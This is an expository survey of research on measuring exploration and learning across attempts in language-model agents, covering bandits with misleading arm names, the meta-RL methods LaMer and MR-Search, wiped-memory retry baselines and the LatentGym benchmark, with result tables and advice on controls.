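A language model may be biased toward some actions before it tries any. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured this on a bandit whose three arms always pay 75, 50 and 25, so one pull of each is enough to find the best. The experiment varied only the arms' names, which were either random strings or "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The descriptive names either matched the payouts or had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The scores below are regret as a share of the maximum, so 0 is perfect, and an agent that picks an arm at random and never tries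 another averages 0.5.

| Model | Random names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB, which cannot read names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB. Qwen3's perfect score with correct names isn't evidence of learning, because it chose the right arm from the start. With swapped names, Qwen3 and OLMo lost most of the available reward. Gemini was less affected, but in a clothing recommendation task with misleading item names, its regret rose from 0.15 to 0.56. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so small differences mean little, but the swings from 0.00 to 0.79 are large enough to matter.

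A tester should run each task with uninformative, helpful and misleading names, because an agent that succeeds with natural names could be using prior knowledge, the payouts, or both.

Models can also respond to what they associate with the payout numbers. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payout, which left the best arm unchanged, but the models explored much more because the numbers were now negative. This complicates the reward controls described earlier. Negating every reward changes which arm is best, but it may also make the model explore more. Swapping payouts between arms changes the best arm while keeping the numbers in their usual range.

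### Telling the model to explore

If the prompt tells a model to explore, the test may not show whether the model would have decided to explore on its own. When Austin and colleagues warned models about misleading names and added "Make sure to explore", the models tried more arms. Regret usually fell when the names were misleading and rose when they were helpful, so the instruction did not teach the models when exploring was worthwhile. In a larger experiment by Choi and colleagues, models told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than if they had chosen helpers at random.

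Running the test with an instruction to explore shows whether the model can explore, and running it without the instruction shows whether it does so unprompted. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can explore by putting them in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task and asking them to find out as much as possible in at most 100 steps. They scored each model by the percentage of important places, objects and states it discovered.

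Each model's findings then went to the same Qwen3-4B model, which used them to carry out tasks. Keeping the second model the same shows how useful each explorer's findings were:

| Explorer | Discovered | Change in the second model's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

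Poor exploration was worse than none because it filled the context with incomplete or irrelevant findings. Training on task success alone also made Qwen3-4B explore less. When Ye and colleagues alternated this training with rollouts that rewarded discovery, the model solved 79.5% of tasks after an exploration phase, compared with 73.5% for the model trained on task success alone.

Testers should measure exploration from a model's actions, because the model's own account is poor evidence of it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. But how strongly they stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool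 that estimated uncertainty.

### LaMer: training across repeated attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues train a language model on lifetimes of up to three attempts at one task. Their method, LaMer, works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task, such as a Minesweeper board.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
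3. The task restarts from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context.
4. The lifetime ends with the first success or the third failure.

Training credits each action with the reward from its own attempt plus the rewards from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt in between. If the reward for success is 1, given at the end of an attempt, an action that makes a useful discovery in a failed first attempt gets a credit of 0.6 when the second attempt succeeds, ignoring discounting within attempts. Training also updates how the model writes reflections, using the reward from the next attempt. The weights do not change at test time.

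Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Webshop, a simulated shopping site. They compared LaMer with prompting and with four standard reinforcement learning methods that train on separate attempts. LaMer and these methods used the same number of attempts for each weight update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three:

| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
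|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 6.8 → 12.9 | 4.5 → 8.6 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| Prompting with written reflection | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| PPO | 12.5 → 16.8 | 29.7 → 35.5 | 53.1 → 54.9 |
| RLOO | 13.5 → 18.8 | 48.8 → 51.6 | 67.6 → 69.1 |
| GRPO | 22.9 → 27.0 | 36.3 → 40.4 | 72.9 → 73.0 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

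After three attempts, LaMer leads GiGPO, the best of the other methods, by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on Minesweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* gives the gains as 11, 14 and 19 points, which swaps the Minesweeper and Webshop figures.

LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt at Minesweeper and Webshop, as expected of an agent that gives up early reward to gain information. Written reflection made little difference without training but a large difference after it. Models trained to carry over only their reflections solved 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8% of the three kinds of task, more than models that also kept the full record. Models that kept only the record solved 34.8% of Sokoban tasks, fewer than GiGPO.

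The three games also test different things. In Minesweeper, the mines are hidden but stay in the same place between attempts, so an agent can avoid the mine that ended its first attempt. The whole puzzle is visible in Sokoban, so earlier attempts can help only by showing which plans failed.

On harder versions of Sokoban and Minesweeper, with more boxes or mines, both LaMer and standard reinforcement learning solved fewer tasks. At the hardest settings, LaMer still led by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on Minesweeper. To test LaMer on unfamiliar tasks, Jiang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based household. They trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time and standard reinforcement learning 58.1%. On chores that involved two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. However, the household and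 many of its actions were familiar from training.

### Retries with and without history

LaMer's score after three attempts counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Such a score usually rises with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. The fair baseline is the same agent with the same number of attempts, but with its history wiped between attempts.

Suppose a safe has ten equally likely codes, numbered 1 to 10, and the agent may try one code per attempt. Without memory, it guesses at random each time, so its chance of opening the safe within k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If it remembers its failures, it can avoid repeating them. If the safe also indicates whether the correct code is higher or lower, the agent can try 5 first, then 2 or 8, and have at most two codes left after a second failure.

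| Chance of opening the safe within | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent retries | 10% | 19% | 27.1% |
| History, told only that the code was wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| History, told "higher" or "lower" | 10% | 30% | 70% |

In the last row, the chance of having succeeded rises by 60 percentage points between the first attempt and the third. Extra attempts alone account for 17.1 points, and using the history accounts for the other 42.9. In the middle row, the agent remembers every failure perfectly, but its chance is only 2.9 points higher than with independent retries because each failure provides little information.

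The first-attempt score alone is not enough to estimate the score for independent retries. If GiGPO had the same 41.6% chance on every Sokoban puzzle and its attempts were independent, it would solve 80% within three attempts, but it solved 44.1%. Some puzzles are much harder for it than others, and a model that varies its moves very little also tends to repeat its mistakes. At the extreme, an agent that always tries 5 on the safe stays at 10% however many attempts it gets.

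This matters for LaMer because its moves varied more than those of the model trained by standard reinforcement learning, so it might gain more from retries even with an empty context. Running LaMer's own weights for three attempts and wiping the context after each would isolate its use of history. Every memory setting that Jiang and colleagues compared kept the record, the reflections or both, so their results don't show how much of LaMer's lead over GiGPO comes from history.

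Both conditions should use the same weights, task prompt, sampling settings and stopping rule. A third condition should supply history from another task, to catch cases where any extra text would make the model try something new. A report should give the number of tokens as well as the number of attempts, since writing reflections and reading a longer context add computation even when the number of attempts is equal.

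Song and colleagues made the main comparison on the Game of 24, where attempts with history solved far more problems than the same number of independent attempts. That difference is much better evidence of learning than a rising score from one agent with history.

### Notes, summaries and retrieved records

A language-model agent's saved notes, summaries and retrieved records all count as internal state, so a wiped-memory control has to clear them along with the conversation. Notes are also easy to experiment on because people can read them. With LaMer, for instance, one could swap the reflection on one Minesweeper board for a reflection on another. If the agent still does well, the reflection probably contained general advice about the game. If its success drops to the level of independent retries or below, the details about the original board mattered.

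### Searching again without feedback

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes MR-Search, which trains a model across repeated attempts at questions that require a search engine. The model searches Wikipedia and gives an answer, then reflects and tries again with its earlier searches in the context. In training, a program compares every answer with the correct one, and each attempt gets credit for later improvements. At test time the agent receives no reward or other indication of whether an answer was right, so it can learn only from the documents it retrieves and its own reasoning about them.

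Xiao and colleagues score the agent's last valid answer. This is stricter than counting a success on any attempt, because an agent that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one gets no credit. On seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of MR-Search averaged 46.0% after three attempts, compared with 42.1% for Search-R1, a method that trains on single attempts. For the 3-billion-parameter versions, the scores were 41.4% and 34.7%. Another table in the paper gives the larger Search-R1 model an average of 43.5%, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

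Search-R1 also got extra attempts, either by reflecting and trying again, as MR-Search does, or by answering several times independently, with the most common answer used as the final one. Reflection improved Search-R1 only marginally, whereas MR-Search improved much more and kept improving beyond the three attempts used in training. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain MR-Search's lead. But the comparison doesn't include independent attempts by the trained MR-Search model, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of better searching from that of better use of earlier attempts.

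In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues treated the first two attempts as exploration and rewarded only the success of the last two. The early attempts could still get credit for helping the later ones, as in First-Explore. This raised the score from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a harder set of questions that require long searches, but lowered the average on the other seven sets from 46.0% to 44.2%. When they instead gave attempts no credit for helping later ones, that average fell to 43.8%.

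### Improvement on unfamiliar and changing maps

The January 2025 study by Rentschler and Roberts trained Llama 3.1 8B on a more traditional task, the Frozen Lake grid described in the section on choosing tasks. It used training data from 250 maps and shuffled the trials so that performance did not improve steadily from one to the next. Algorithm distillation depends on that steady improvement, but the study used Q-learning, which could estimate the value of each action from unordered trials. Training on mostly failed trials worked about as well as training on mostly successful ones.

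On 50 new maps, the agent reached the goal in about 10% of early trials. Rentschler and Roberts report an improvement of about 900% over 30 trials. However, they phased out forced random actions over the first 20 trials, which may explain part of the rise, because even a policy that learned nothing would improve on this schedule if it was better than random play. Running the same schedule with the context wiped would show how much of the rise came from learning. The test on larger maps needs the same control.

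Their test of a changing environment is better evidence. After 30 trials the map, including the holes, start and goal, changed without notice. The agent's score, averaged over 50 runs, dropped and then recovered almost to its previous level. According to their description, the agent chose all its own actions after the twentieth trial, so a gradual handover of control cannot explain the recovery.

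In another test, Rentschler and Roberts supplied the history themselves. It contained two crossing paths, one leading to the goal and the other to a hole. To succeed, the agent had to start along one path and switch to the other, and it did so in all five trials. This shows that the agent could combine evidence from different attempts, but not that it would have found either path without the supplied history.

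### Measuring learning across a series of games

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model with frozen weights improves across related games. Each lifetime is usually ten games that share a hidden pattern. In one example, the model has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told "higher" or "lower" after each guess. The number always comes from the same small set, such as 592, 781 and 926, though it seems random. Finding it by repeatedly halving the range takes about nine guesses, but a model that has noticed the pattern can try those three numbers first.

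The prompt has three versions, which separate some of the abilities discussed above. The first does not mention a pattern, the second hints that there may be one, and the third describes it. Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often treated each game as new and went back to halving the range. In one series with the hint, Gemini noted in its tenth game that all nine earlier numbers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, but still opened with 5,365, the middle of the full range.

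In some games, describing the pattern lowered the score, because the models applied it too rigidly or broke other rules to follow it. This undermines the usual way of estimating the oracle's score, which is to give the agent the hidden fact. A language model that does badly with the fact may have misused it, so its score can't be treated as the highest the task allows.

These three models are no longer the strongest. The stronger models that Huang and colleagues tested scored much higher when they could keep their experience, so not all language-model agents fail to use earlier tasks.

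Mittal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in two ways, on single games and on whole series of ten. The table shows the total reward over ten number-guessing games and, in brackets, the change in reward from the first game to the last:

| Training | Patterns seen in training | New patterns | Trained only on other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.23 (−18%) | 2.82 (−49%) | 2.97 (−45%) |
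| Single games | 3.36 (−11%) | 4.03 (−9%) | – |
| Series of games | 5.78 (+75%) | 6.11 (+23%) | 3.57 (−9%) |

Training on single games made the model better at guessing numbers, but only training on series of games made it improve from one game to the next. The same was true on new patterns. The last column is weaker evidence. A model trained on series of other games earned more total reward than the untrained one, but its reward per game still fell slightly from the first game to the last, which the total alone doesn't show.

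To separate gathering evidence from using it, Mittal and colleagues let one agent play the first K games and then gave its full history to another agent, which played the rest. They write the second agent's reward as

R(A → B) = r_{K+1} + … + r_N,

where A collects the history, B uses it and N is the number of games. Changing A while keeping B the same measures the value of A's evidence. Changing B while keeping A the same measures how well B uses it.

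In number guessing, replacing a single-game agent with a series-trained one in the second role raised the later reward by 13% to 30%. The same replacement in the first role raised it by only 0.7% to 17%. So in this game, the training mainly improved how agents used evidence. But number guessing leaves little room for better exploration, because any agent that wins a game discovers one of the recurring numbers. In the other games, the larger benefit sometimes came from exploration.
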